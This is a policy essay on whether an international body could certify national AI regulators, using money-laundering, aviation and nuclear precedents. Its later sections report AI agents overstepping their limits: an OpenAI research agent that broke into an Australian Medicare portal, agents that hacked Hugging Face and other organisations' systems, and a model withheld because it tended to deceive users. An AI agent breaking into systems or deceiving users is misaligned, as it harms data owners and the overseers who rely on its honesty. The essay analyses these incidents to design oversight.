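China has export controls of its own. In 2020 its government added some AI technologies, including speech recognition and personalised recommendations, to the list of technologies that companies need a licence to export.

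Beijing could make such licences depend on the quality of the importing country's AI regulator, as Washington could with chips. If both did so with different standards, a country might have to choose which to satisfy. A single certificate that both recognised would avoid this, but it would require far more agreement than they have shown so far.

### Would exporters use certificates for their own ends?

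American chip policy has always had aims besides safety. The Biden administration wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails", and the Trump administration has a programme to sell allies complete packages of American chips, models and applications. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) presents the programme as support for the country's AI industry. The November rule also favours American companies by exempting qualifying buyers with an American parent company from the new licence requirement in the five countries it added to the licensing system. Microsoft, for example, could equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence that a Malaysian competitor would need.

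An exporter with these interests could misuse certification by failing a competent regulator to hurt a commercial rival, or by passing a weak one because the regulator's government was about to buy 200,000 chips. The second danger looks more serious to me, because over the past two years large buyers have offered investment and Washington has accepted it.

An independent certifier would help with both dangers, because the exporter could no longer rate the importing country's regulator itself. Washington couldn't credibly blame Brazil's regulator for a refusal to sell chips if the IAIO had certified it, and selling to a Gulf state that had failed certification would at least be an open breach of the rules. Trager and colleagues propose a mixed board partly to keep governments from using the certifier for unrelated political ends.

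Even with an independent certifier, an exporting country could accept another country's grade and still refuse it chips for undisclosed security reasons, because the IAIO design makes a certificate necessary for an export but not sufficient. A stronger version would borrow from the diffusion rule, under which officials reviewed applications from the 18 partners with a presumption of approval. Exporting countries could promise the same presumption to every certified country and give the certifier written reasons for any refusal.

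Such a promise would also have to last. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the United States issued a worldwide rule, withdrew it, drafted and withdrew another, and then put new licence requirements on five countries. Thailand took two years and nine months to fix its aviation regulator well enough for ICAO to lift its warning. A government has little reason to spend that long building an AI regulator in return for chips if the terms are likely to change before it finishes.

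## Which states would certification bind?

Stable terms would make certification more attractive, but some governments would face more pressure than others. The pressure depends on how much a state would lose if others excluded it, and on whether those others could tolerate the harm to themselves. A dependent state, meaning one that relies on foreign chips, cloud computing or frontier models, would lose a great deal, while excluding it would do little harm to most of its trading partners. A leading AI power, whose own firms build frontier models, could manage alone for longer, and excluding it would also harm its customers.

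Both conditions have to hold, because even a ruinous penalty puts little pressure on a government that never expects to face it. The expected loss can be estimated by multiplying the loss from exclusion by the chance that other states would actually exclude the country, and then compared with the cost of meeting the standards. The table makes this comparison for three invented states, in billions of dollars a year.

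| | Tavia | Brandel | Ostrania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Imports its chips and models | Makes a machine that every chip factory needs | Builds frontier models |
| Its loss if others exclude it | 2 | 8 | 30 |
| The others' loss | 0.1 | 20 | 300 |
| Chance that they do it | 90% | 30% | 5% |
| Expected loss | 1.8 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Cost of meeting the standards | 0.2 | 1 | 10 |

Exclusion would cost Ostrania fifteen times as much as Tavia, but Ostrania's expected loss is smaller because hardly anyone believes that its customers would give up their best AI systems. Tavia and Brandel would both comply. Ostrania would comply only if it put the chance of exclusion above one in three, because exclusion would cost it $30 billion and compliance $10 billion. Compliance would cost that much because Ostrania's developers would have to delay or withdraw their most valuable models.

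The IAIO's automatic bans are meant to make exclusion certain. But a member facing its share of a $300 billion loss could repeal its ban, and Ostrania's officials would know that. Britain stopped requiring automatic checks on customers from grey-listed countries in June 2026, when far less was at stake.

### The United States and its company owners

In *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016), the FATF gave the United States its worst mark, non-compliant, on Recommendation 24, which asks countries to make sure that the authorities can find out who really owns a company. It also gave the country a low rating on the matching outcome. Two senior Justice Department officials, Caldwell and McCord, agreed in *Financial Action Task Force Report Recognizes U.S. Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorist Financing* that the country needed to act.

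The FATF's ordinary tests explain, without any favouritism, why it did not grey-list the United States. The country had one low rating and two moderate ones on the eleven outcomes, and poor ratings on ten of the 40 Recommendations, half the number that would have led to a review. It came closest on the six basic Recommendations, where it had two poor ratings and a third would have led to a review. These tests count failings without weighing the damage they do abroad. A gap in American company law can obstruct fraud investigators around the world, but it counts for no more than the same gap in a country with a few thousand companies.

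Congress then passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required companies to report their real owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit. Reporting began in January 2024, and in March the FATF raised the US rating on Recommendation 24 to largely compliant (FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024)). JD Supra reports that the FATF attributed the upgrade partly to the act.

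The reform lasted about a year. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted domestic companies and American owners, to reduce the burden on legitimate businesses. The exemption covered more than 99% of the entities that had been required to report, according to *Corporate Transparency* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. GAO recommended that the Treasury work out how to deal with the resulting gap, but the Treasury disagreed. In August 2026 FinCEN made the exemption permanent. It had received about 15 million reports from domestic companies, and it plans to delete the information it holds on Americans.

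Other reforms since 2016 have stalled too. The Treasury delayed its rules for investment advisers, and a court in Texas halted new reporting on home sales while an appeal goes ahead, according to *What to Know About the U.S. FATF Evaluation, and Why It Matters*, a fact sheet from the FACT Coalition, which campaigns for financial transparency.

FATF evaluators visited the United States from 9 to 27 March 2026. The plenary adopted their report in October, and the FATF published it on 1 December. Pycraft (2026), in *FATF US evaluation 2026*, describes the result:

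- The country has high or substantial effectiveness on nine of the eleven outcomes. Its two low ratings are for company ownership and for the supervision of lawyers, estate agents and similar trades.
- Its rating on Recommendation 24 fell to partially compliant. The evaluators estimated that the narrowed rule would cover 11,667 foreign companies a year, while the original rule was meant to cover 32 million companies.
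- It goes into enhanced follow-up, the stricter of the FATF's two reporting tracks, which is separate from the grey list. It has three years to carry out a list of key actions, which include ending the exemption for American owners.

The Treasury had already presented the result in November as recognition that the American system is effective. PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026) led with the weaknesses but also reported the FATF's view that the system is otherwise mature and highly capable.

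The Treasury made the exemption permanent two months before the FATF plenary was due to discuss the evaluation, which suggests it had little fear of the FATF. Kuwait, which the FATF grey-listed in the same year, had worse ratings overall, so the FATF applied the same tests to both countries. But Kuwait has to improve its register of company owners to get off a list that may be costing it foreign money, while the United States is removing most of the entries from its own register without any comparable penalty.

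Just Security's *The Financial Action Task Force* (2026), written during the evaluators' visit, argues that Washington can't easily ignore the FATF, because the dollar's place in world payments gives the United States a stake in the system and because it would lose its unusually large influence over the rules if it left. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced its withdrawal from 66 international organisations, but it stayed in the FATF and let the evaluators in. This is evidence that a leading power may accept an inspection it dislikes, but much weaker evidence that it will follow the recommendations. A better test will come in late 2029, when the three years run out and unfinished actions should trigger the FATF's automatic measures.

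### Why the FATF has not listed Russia

The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine, but said Russia still had to follow the standards and pay its dues. On the same day it put South Africa and Nigeria on the grey list, as Dawn reported.

Before the FATF's October 2024 plenary, Ukraine asked for Russia to be blacklisted and submitted a dossier on Russia's dealings with North Korea and Iran, the financing of the Wagner mercenary force, and the laundering of money from stolen Ukrainian grain. Listing Russia would have required a consensus of all 40 members, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Anti-money laundering watchdog refuses to blacklist Russia* (2024). UNN's *FATF refuses to blacklist Russia at Ukraine's request* cites Reuters sources who said that China, India, Saudi Arabia and South Africa were among those that refused, though one source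 described the decision as a postponement to collect more evidence. South Africa took part in the decision even though it was on the grey list at the time.

In *Ministry of Finance urges the FATF to blacklist russia*, Ukraine's Ministry of Finance accuses Moscow of threatening to change commercial and defence arrangements with India unless India helped to block further action. The ministry is not a neutral source, but countries that trade heavily with Russia had an obvious reason to object to a blacklisting, since their banks would have had to examine every Russian payment. They could also argue in good faith that the list is for countries with weak financial controls, and that Ukraine was asking the FATF to punish Russia for a war.

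The voting rules contributed to this outcome. Because the FATF decides by consensus, a country's allies cannot raise its rating on their own, but they can block a decision to list it. If an AI certifier needed consensus to withdraw a certificate, a single ally on the board could block the withdrawal of China's or the United States' certificate. If it needed consensus to grant one, either power could keep the other out. A qualified majority would avoid both problems, but neither power is likely to accept that rule if it expects to lose the vote.

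In June 2000 the FATF listed Russia among 15 "non-cooperative" countries and territories, none of them FATF members. Russia passed a law against money laundering in 2001, came off the list in October 2002 and joined the FATF in 2003. It was a nuclear power then too, but it wanted foreign investment and a seat in the organisation, and as a non-member it had no vote. A large state can therefore respond to a listing much as a small one does, at least when it wants something from the countries that listed it.

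The European Union eventually acted without the FATF. On 3 December 2025 the Commission added Russia to its own list of high-risk countries, citing the weak independence of its financial intelligence unit, poor information on company owners and gaps in its rules on crypto-assets. Russia fit no existing category, so *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/46* (2026) created one for countries that the FATF has suspended but not listed. EU banks must run enhanced checks on transactions involving Russian companies and citizens. In *Russia added to the EU’s ‘blacklist’ of money-laundering jurisdictions* (2025), the Warsaw research institute OSW expects banks in China, India and the United Arab Emirates to reduce their Russian business to protect their relationships with EU banks.

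If that forecast is right, a large market can put pressure on a major power after an international body has failed to agree. But by then the EU had little trade with Russia left to lose. That trade had fallen to about €13 billion in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since 2002, and Russia accounted for about 1% of the EU's external trade. The EU had spent almost four years reducing its dependence on Russia before it listed the country, and it has made no similar preparations to do without American AI.

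### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX shows that other countries can block a leading power's product without an audit or a vote. The FAA had left much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing's own employees. New software on the MAX relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the nose down when that sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitching up too steeply.

False sensor readings set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, and both aircraft crashed. China's regulator grounded the MAX on 11 March. Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom and the EU's aviation agency followed the next day. The FAA continued to vouch for the aircraft and grounded it only on 13 March, a few hours after Canada closed its airspace to the MAX.

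Airlines could cope with the groundings because they had fewer than 400 of the aircraft worldwide and could fly others instead. No government downgraded the FAA, though, and US airlines kept flying abroad in their other aircraft. The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020. The EU's agency did so in January 2021, after its own review, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. Two crashes and the loss of foreign trust led Congress to tighten the certification law in December 2020, after years in which the FAA's good audit results had given no warning.

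Refusing a single model is a serious exception to the dependence argument, because the states refusing it would give up less. A group of governments might never cut off all American AI, but it could refuse one model that had caused a disaster and keep buying the rest. The refusal would work best against a model that runs only on its developer's servers. But it would come after the harm that certification is supposed to prevent.

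### What middle powers could withhold

None of the 22 leaders and ministers who signed the September 2026 call threatened anyone. The table shows what some of their governments could withhold from the United States or China.

| Government | What it could withhold | What weakens the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's chip-making machines, and the servicing that keeps them running | The machines contain American parts, and China already can't buy the newest ones |
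| Germany | The mirrors and lasers inside those machines | They go to ASML, so Germany would first have to harm a Dutch company |
| EU | Access to its market, including through the AI Act's power to withdraw a model | Only eight of its 27 member governments signed |
| Norway, United Arab Emirates | Investment, and in the Emirates also sites for data centres | Other investors would buy the shares, and the Emirates need American chips |
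| Canada, Australia, Singapore | Government contracts | Their own agencies would lose the best models |

The Netherlands would find it hard to use its chipmaking machines against the United States, even though they look like the strongest source of leverage. Most American AI chips are made in Taiwan, so the Netherlands would have to stop supplying Taiwan as well. Existing machines would keep working for a while, and Washington could retaliate by cutting off the light sources that an ASML subsidiary makes in San Diego. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan also have a strong hold on the supply chain, but they did not sign the call. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive chemicals used in the most advanced chip factories. Taiwan isn't a member of the UN, and it relies on American weapons for its defence. Japan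 and South Korea have defence treaties with the United States.

China is more exposed than the United States because it still needs foreign chips and chipmaking machines. The Netherlands and the United States have shown that they are willing to withhold these. But they have already done so for security reasons, so they would have less left to withhold if China's regulator failed an audit. Restoring some access would be a more useful offer, but the IAIO's design doesn't promise that to certified countries.

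A threat by Canada and Germany to close their markets to all American or all Chinese models would be hard to believe. If they excluded American models, the best remaining ones would mostly be Chinese, and excluding Chinese models would make them depend even more on American ones. Excluding both would leave their companies with much weaker tools than their competitors have.

A smaller penalty could put more pressure on a leading power. Suppose the coalition facing Ostrania drops the threat of a total ban and threatens only to stop buying its AI for public bodies. That would cost Ostrania $5 billion a year instead of $30 billion. But it would cost the coalition only $10 billion, so the chance that it would act might rise from 5% to 70%. Ostrania's expected loss would then rise from $1.5 billion to $3.5 billion. That is still too little to make it accept the whole standard at a cost of $10 billion,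 but enough to make it accept something cheaper, such as giving the coalition's testers its new models before release, if that cost $1 billion.

The signatories would therefore do better to set a few specific conditions and refuse to buy unless they are met. The EU has the legal power to begin, and the other governments could write the same conditions into their purchasing contracts. Certification of the whole American system would be a much larger demand, and the signatories don't have the leverage to enforce it.

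### Rules written by others

Governments that expect to fail an audit often object that they had no part in writing the standards, and this objection is strong against the FATF. The G7 started it with only 16 members, as Lawfare notes, and most of the jurisdictions it judges are still not members. None of the 18 jurisdictions on the grey list has a vote on the standards or on its own listing. Soon after the FATF began listing jurisdictions, *Cleaning Up Anti-Money Laundering Strategies* (Doyle, 2002) argued that its tactics needlessly violated international law.

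The objection would be stronger for AI. Most countries have some criminal money to deal with, but very few have a company that builds frontier models. A Kenyan minister could fairly ask why Kenya should pay for a licensing system while American and Chinese developers, whose models pose most of the danger, answer to governments that nobody can penalise. If the minister got no good answer, Kenya could turn to China's new AI organisation instead.

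The usual reply is to give these countries a voice. The FATF has slowly been moving in this direction. In February 2026 its members agreed on measures to increase the participation of the regional bodies (FATF). In June a new strategy group brought together the heads of those bodies, and Jamaica and Nigeria took part in the plenary in their own right, as guests (FATF (2026)). The members also chose an Indian official as vice-president. But the strategy group only gives advice, and guests don't vote. The IAIO proposal would reserve board seats for less advanced states from the start, which is better than adding a consultative group decades later. Those seats would matter most if their holders could vote on the standards, because a rule too expensive for a small country can be stopped at that vote.

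Technical help, such as ICAO's specialists and the IAIO's proposed monitoring service, addresses the complaint that poor countries can't afford to comply, but it would not help much with unequal treatment. Just Security warned that the FATF would undermine its credibility unless it held the United States to the same standard as everyone else. The FATF did so in its ratings, publicly giving the United States, its most powerful member, two low marks. An AI certifier would need to be at least as willing to publish a bad result for the United States or China, even if no penalty followed.

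Shared benefits would probably persuade dependent states more than either. The leaders who signed the September call wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", according to the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland. A certifier could give certified countries computing time for their universities and hospitals, or early access to models that help defend computer networks. Benefits that governments could not otherwise get would give them a reason to accept rules they did not write. However, the most likely donors are the companies and governments that already control the chips, so dependent states would remain about as dependent as before.

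### Is it worth certifying dependent states alone?

If about a hundred countries accepted certification but the United States and China never did, the certifier would have no authority over the regulation of most frontier models. Certification might also do harm if people in certified countries came to believe that somebody had checked the models they use, when the audit covered only their own regulator. And small countries that assigned specialists to prepare for audits would have fewer available to investigate fraud or faulty medical devices.

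There are still good reasons to certify national regulators. A developer facing strict rules at home would have fewer lax countries to move to, and a data centre in a certified country could not quietly take on customers that others had refused. Regulators could also better protect their citizens from harmful uses of AI, wherever the models came from.

Dangerous abilities also become cheaper to reproduce. At the rate Ho and colleagues cite, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $10 million in four years, which companies in dozens of dependent states could afford. A competent regulator takes years to build, so a country that wants one by then should start now.

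On balance, a system for dependent states seems worth having if it relies more on help and benefits than on trade bans. Harsh penalties would be hard to justify when the states with the most dangerous models are exempt in practice, and mild ones would probably be enough. In the first example, Tavia would comply even if it saw only a 15% chance of exclusion, because its expected loss of $300 million would exceed the $200 million cost of a better regulator.

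## Can certification enforce limits that states administer themselves?

Suppose Tavia, the invented state that imports its chips and models, builds a good regulator and earns a certificate. The certificate records that the regulator has legal powers, trained staff and a history of using both. But to enforce a limit on AI, Tavia also has to make sure nobody builds a forbidden model or uses a permitted one in a forbidden way. An auditor can observe the regulator's capacity but can only infer from it whether people are complying.

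That inference can fail in four ways. The regulator may lack the skill to spot a breach, it may go easy on a company the government wants to succeed, a firm may deceive the regulator, or the state may secretly break the rule itself. A certificate's value depends on how often a country with one of these problems would still pass the audit.

The table shows each fault separately, on the assumption that 20 of 100 countries have it and that auditors pass 90% of the countries without it. The pass rates for countries with the fault are guesses.

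| Fault | Faulty countries that pass | Share of certified countries with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator lacks skill | 20% | 5% |
| A firm deceives the regulator | 70% | 16% |
| The regulator favours a national champion | 50% | 12% |
| The state breaks the rule in secret | 85% | 19% |

In the first row, four of the 20 unskilled regulators pass, along with 72 of the other 80, so four of the 76 certified countries have an unskilled regulator. A certificate therefore reduces the chance that a country's regulator is unskilled from 20% to 5%, but it reduces the chance of a secret state breach only from 20% to 19%.

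### How well an audit would find each fault

A lack of skill is the easiest problem to find. ICAO's auditors found in one visit that Thailand had too few qualified inspectors, and an auditor of AI regulators could count a regulator's testers and give them reference models to examine. The finding could soon go out of date, though, because a regulator with six good testers might lose three of them to better-paid jobs at AI companies.

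Deception by a firm is much harder to detect. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about the software later involved in both 737 MAX crashes, although a jury acquitted one of the pilots in 2022. The FAA staff who decided what airline pilots had to learn thought the software worked only in rare, high-speed conditions, so they left it out of their report. An ICAO auditor reviewing the file would have found a report that seemed complete and was written by qualified people.

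An AI developer could mislead a regulator in the same way about how much computing power it had used. Ansari's hardware study found that the European, American and British approaches all relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical means of checking them. An auditor probably couldn't catch the lie, but could ask whether the regulator had ever compared a developer's figure with a data centre's records. If not, the auditor could at least report that the regulator would be easy to deceive.

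The nearest financial example of favouritism is Germany's handling of Wirecard, a payments company and star of the German stock market. After the *Financial Times* reported suspected fraud at the company in early 2019, the financial regulator, BaFin, temporarily banned investors from betting on a fall in its share price. BaFin also filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. Wirecard collapsed in June 2020, after admitting that €1.9 billion on its books probably did not exist. It is hard to prove whether BaFin meant to protect the company or misjudged it.

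European regulators reviewed BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, within months of Wirecard's collapse and warned that the finance ministry could influence its work. They already knew which case to examine. An AI auditor who didn't know where to look could compare how a regulator treats domestic and foreign developers. If the regulator approves domestic models in 9 days on average and foreign ones in 40, it should have to explain the difference.

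Public complaints could also guide the auditor. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a private watchdog, alleged that OpenAI might have broken California's AI law by releasing models without publishing risk assessments it had promised (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). An auditor would only need to find out whether the state had investigated the allegation, not whether it was true.

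Secret breaches by the state are the hardest for certification to detect. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and accounted for the material Iraq had declared. Iraq was meanwhile trying to enrich uranium for a bomb elsewhere on the same site and at undeclared sites. The inspectors learned the scale of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War.

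The IAEA's inspectors were at least looking for nuclear material, whereas an auditor of a civilian AI regulator would be reading files in an office whose staff might know nothing about a secret project. Satellites can pick up the heat of a large undeclared data centre, and electricity use can show roughly how much computing it does. But according to Ansari's hardware study, power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and nobody has published a false-alarm rate. Even if a military project were detected, the IAIO's rules would not cover it.

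### Few developers, many users

Few companies can build models advanced enough to break a limit on frontier capabilities. Belfield estimated in 2024 that oversight could focus on five to ten companies. An auditor could therefore read the regulator's file on every frontier model instead of taking a sample.

The files might still not settle the question. Belfield notes that people often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained or even released, so a developer can break a capability limit without knowing it. A model's abilities can also grow after the regulator has tested it, if someone gives it better tools or more computing power for each answer.

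Developers may be able to avoid limits based on training by building systems that make many attempts at each answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) gives the example of an ability that would take 10^26 operations to train into one kind of system but might take only 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold, in a system that makes many attempts. A regulator could enforce its training rules perfectly and never examine the second system. An auditor should therefore check whether the regulator retests models after release, and with how much computing power.

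Limits on use have the opposite problem, because a single breach may be easy to understand but there are too many users to check. Suppose a country bans software that reads workers' emotions, and its regulator inspects a random 100 of the 40,000 employers that use AI. If it finds no breaches, as many as 3% of those employers, or 1,200, could still be breaking the ban, since a sample of that size would miss them all about 5% of the time.

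The AI Act's ban on using software to read emotions at work has an exception for medical and safety reasons, so an inspector who finds such software also has to find out why the employer uses it. An auditor can't repeat this work across the country, so the practical approach is to draw perhaps 50 complaints at random, follow each to its end, and visit a few employers that nobody has complained about.

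Companies that run models for others could help, because they can see requests that a labour inspector can't. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or control models in use. For fifteen of them, major providers already have the basic technology in production, but these methods are ready only where the provider cooperates and users don't have great skill or resources. Ansari rated none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. The ratings are mainly one researcher's judgement, though a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

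Monitoring of this kind also intrudes on lawful users, because a provider searching for forbidden uses has to examine what its customers write, including patients and journalists. The monitoring would also miss anyone running a downloaded model on their own computer.

### Findings that are three years old

If an organisation audits each country every six years, its latest findings are on average three years old, plus the time it takes to write and adopt a report. At ICAO's recent pace of one full audit per country every 16 years, the average would be eight years, plus that same delay.

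AI companies work to a very different timetable. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models. Six days later, OpenAI announced that it would withhold another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model tended to deceive users (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). A developer that released a model every six weeks would release 26 in three years.

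In 2024, Belfield expected the few companies capable of frontier training runs to carry out only one or two each per year. Developers can make several models from one run, so the number of releases can grow much faster than the number of runs, and a regulator may have to decide on each release.

A law that let a regulator stop a model's release three years ago probably still does, but a test from that time may be far too easy for today's models. A certifier could therefore audit laws every six years and model testing every year, which would cut the average age of its findings on testing to six months.

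**Short-lived certificates** would force the certifier to keep to that schedule. Suppose it sent six people to each of 40 countries every year, and each person spent two weeks there and four weeks on preparation and writing. That comes to 1,440 weeks of work, or about 32 full-time auditors. Governments could easily afford them, but would struggle to find 32 people who can judge model tests and don't already work for a developer or a regulator.

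An expiry date would also weaken an ally's veto. Under consensus voting, an ally could block the withdrawal of a permanent certificate, but it would have to persuade everyone else to renew a certificate that lasted a year.

Continuous reporting would let the certifier monitor a regulator between visits. The regulator could send the date of each approval, the date of the test results and a notice of any serious incident. Software could then flag any model the regulator approved before testing was finished. But the regulator would be reporting on itself, often with figures from the companies it oversees.

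Belfield describes a technical check that would depend less on trust. An auditor would send a cryptographic puzzle to AI chips chosen at random. A chip that didn't solve the puzzle in time might be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn nothing about the work itself. This could expose a company that hid a run on registered chips, but not a state that had kept its chips off the register.

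With **audits after incidents**, the certifier would send inspectors where something had already gone wrong. ICAO set a precedent when it investigated the Ryanair flight that Belarus diverted to Minsk in May 2021, on the pretext of a bomb threat, before arresting a journalist on board. In its first report, in January 2022, ICAO found that the threat was false but could not establish who was responsible. In its second, six months later, it blamed senior Belarusian officials, after an air traffic controller who had left the country gave evidence. An AI certifier would likewise need to give staff at regulators and developers a safe way to contact it.

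Resident inspectors would see more than visiting auditors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear power plants, usually at least two at each, and moves them after some years so that they don't grow too close to the operator. If only ten companies build frontier models, the same arrangement would take about 20 inspectors. They could watch tests as they happened and ask why a run had started early. They would also see trade secrets, so a government would be far more likely to accept inspectors from its own regulator than foreign ones. The certifier could then interview these inspectors and check their reports.

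**International monitoring of firms** would go furthest. Belfield's proposed agency would do this, and the IAIO would offer it to governments that wanted it. International monitors could catch favouritism that a national inspector might tolerate. But this would be a different system, since the certifier would check companies as well as regulators. The leading AI powers would also have to let the monitors in.

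### The Medicare portal breach

A 2026 incident in Australia makes a good test case because the dates are public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs them from emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

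| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the email in an inbox for public tip-offs | 84 |
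| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| 23 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, discloses the breach | 96 |

Certification would probably not have prevented the breach. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the unauthorised access happened during internal training and evaluation, so a regulator that tested models only before their release would have acted too late. A rule on how developers run agents during research, such as a ban on live internet access, would have been useful. According to Smalley and Greig, OpenAI has since blocked live access in its training and evaluation environments.

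Even an excellent Australian regulator would probably not have known what an American company's research agents were doing. An audit of the United States would have been more relevant, but auditors would have found no federal body that licenses frontier models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers laws in California, New York and Illinois on safety frameworks and incident reporting. A good auditor might have noticed that none of the regulators inspected research environments. If the audit had come early enough and the government had acted quickly on that finding, it might have prevented the breach.

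An auditor would not have found the breach in a regulator's files, because OpenAI itself didn't know about it for weeks. The company discovered it by searching billions of past agent runs after its agents hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, in July. Regulators could require similar searches by ordering every frontier developer to check its logs after one serious incident, and such a rule could be very effective. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its agents had compromised at least three organisations' systems.

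An audit would have had the best chance of exposing weak reporting rules. California decided that the Hugging Face hack did not meet its law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under that law, a loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or injury, so the Medicare breach probably wouldn't have been reportable either. An auditor could have found that gap by reading the definition and testing it on a few hypothetical cases.

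Better rules would have removed only part of the delay. If OpenAI had had to notify Australia within 15 days of discovery, which is California's deadline for serious incidents, its email would have arrived by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery. A deadline that starts at discovery also gives a company no reason to look harder for incidents, so a regulator would need a second rule, such as requiring developers to review the logs of any agent with internet access within a week.

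The government was also slow. Services Australia's staff took almost 36 hours to notice the email, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office and the country's AI safety institute heard about the breach. Auditors could test a government's response time with little effort by sending a mock incident report, with the government's consent, and timing how long it took to reach someone who could act.

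Australia plans to create an AI regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models or failing to notify the government rapidly of cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government also accepted 18 recommendations from a review, although the one on incident reporting is only to "consider" a mandatory, time-bound system, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

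Prins Ralston, head of the Australian Computer Society, asked where the plan provided for people capable of doing the testing, a question an auditor would also ask.

### Would a certificate make people less careful?

The best argument for certification is that every other safeguard depends on a capable regulator, and audits are good at finding out whether a country has one. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes how California's law leaves companies to design and disclose their own safety practices while public bodies verify their claims. That can't work if the public bodies lack the staff or the right to do so. Singer and colleagues think California still has to strengthen its evaluation system and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Officials who want money for this would have a stronger case if an international audit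 had found the same weaknesses. In Australia, an audit could have reported before the Medicare breach that the country had no regulator, but the country announced one only almost five months after the breach.

The most serious objection is that a certificate could lead people to drop checks that work better. Suppose ten dangerous foreign models would reach a country's hospitals, banks and public agencies in a year. Without certification, the buyers test the models themselves and reject four, so six get through. With certification, foreign regulators improve and stop three of the ten before release. If the buyers still test as carefully as before, they reject 40% of the remaining seven and about four get through. If they rely on the certificate and stop testing, all seven get through, one more than without certification.

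This can happen even among experts. Before the 737 MAX crashes, foreign aviation authorities had largely relied on the FAA's approval of the aircraft.

Each certificate could list what nobody has checked, which would reduce the danger, and importing governments could keep the right to test any model and refuse it. But the more they used that right, the less work certification would save them, and the less an exporting country would gain by earning a certificate.
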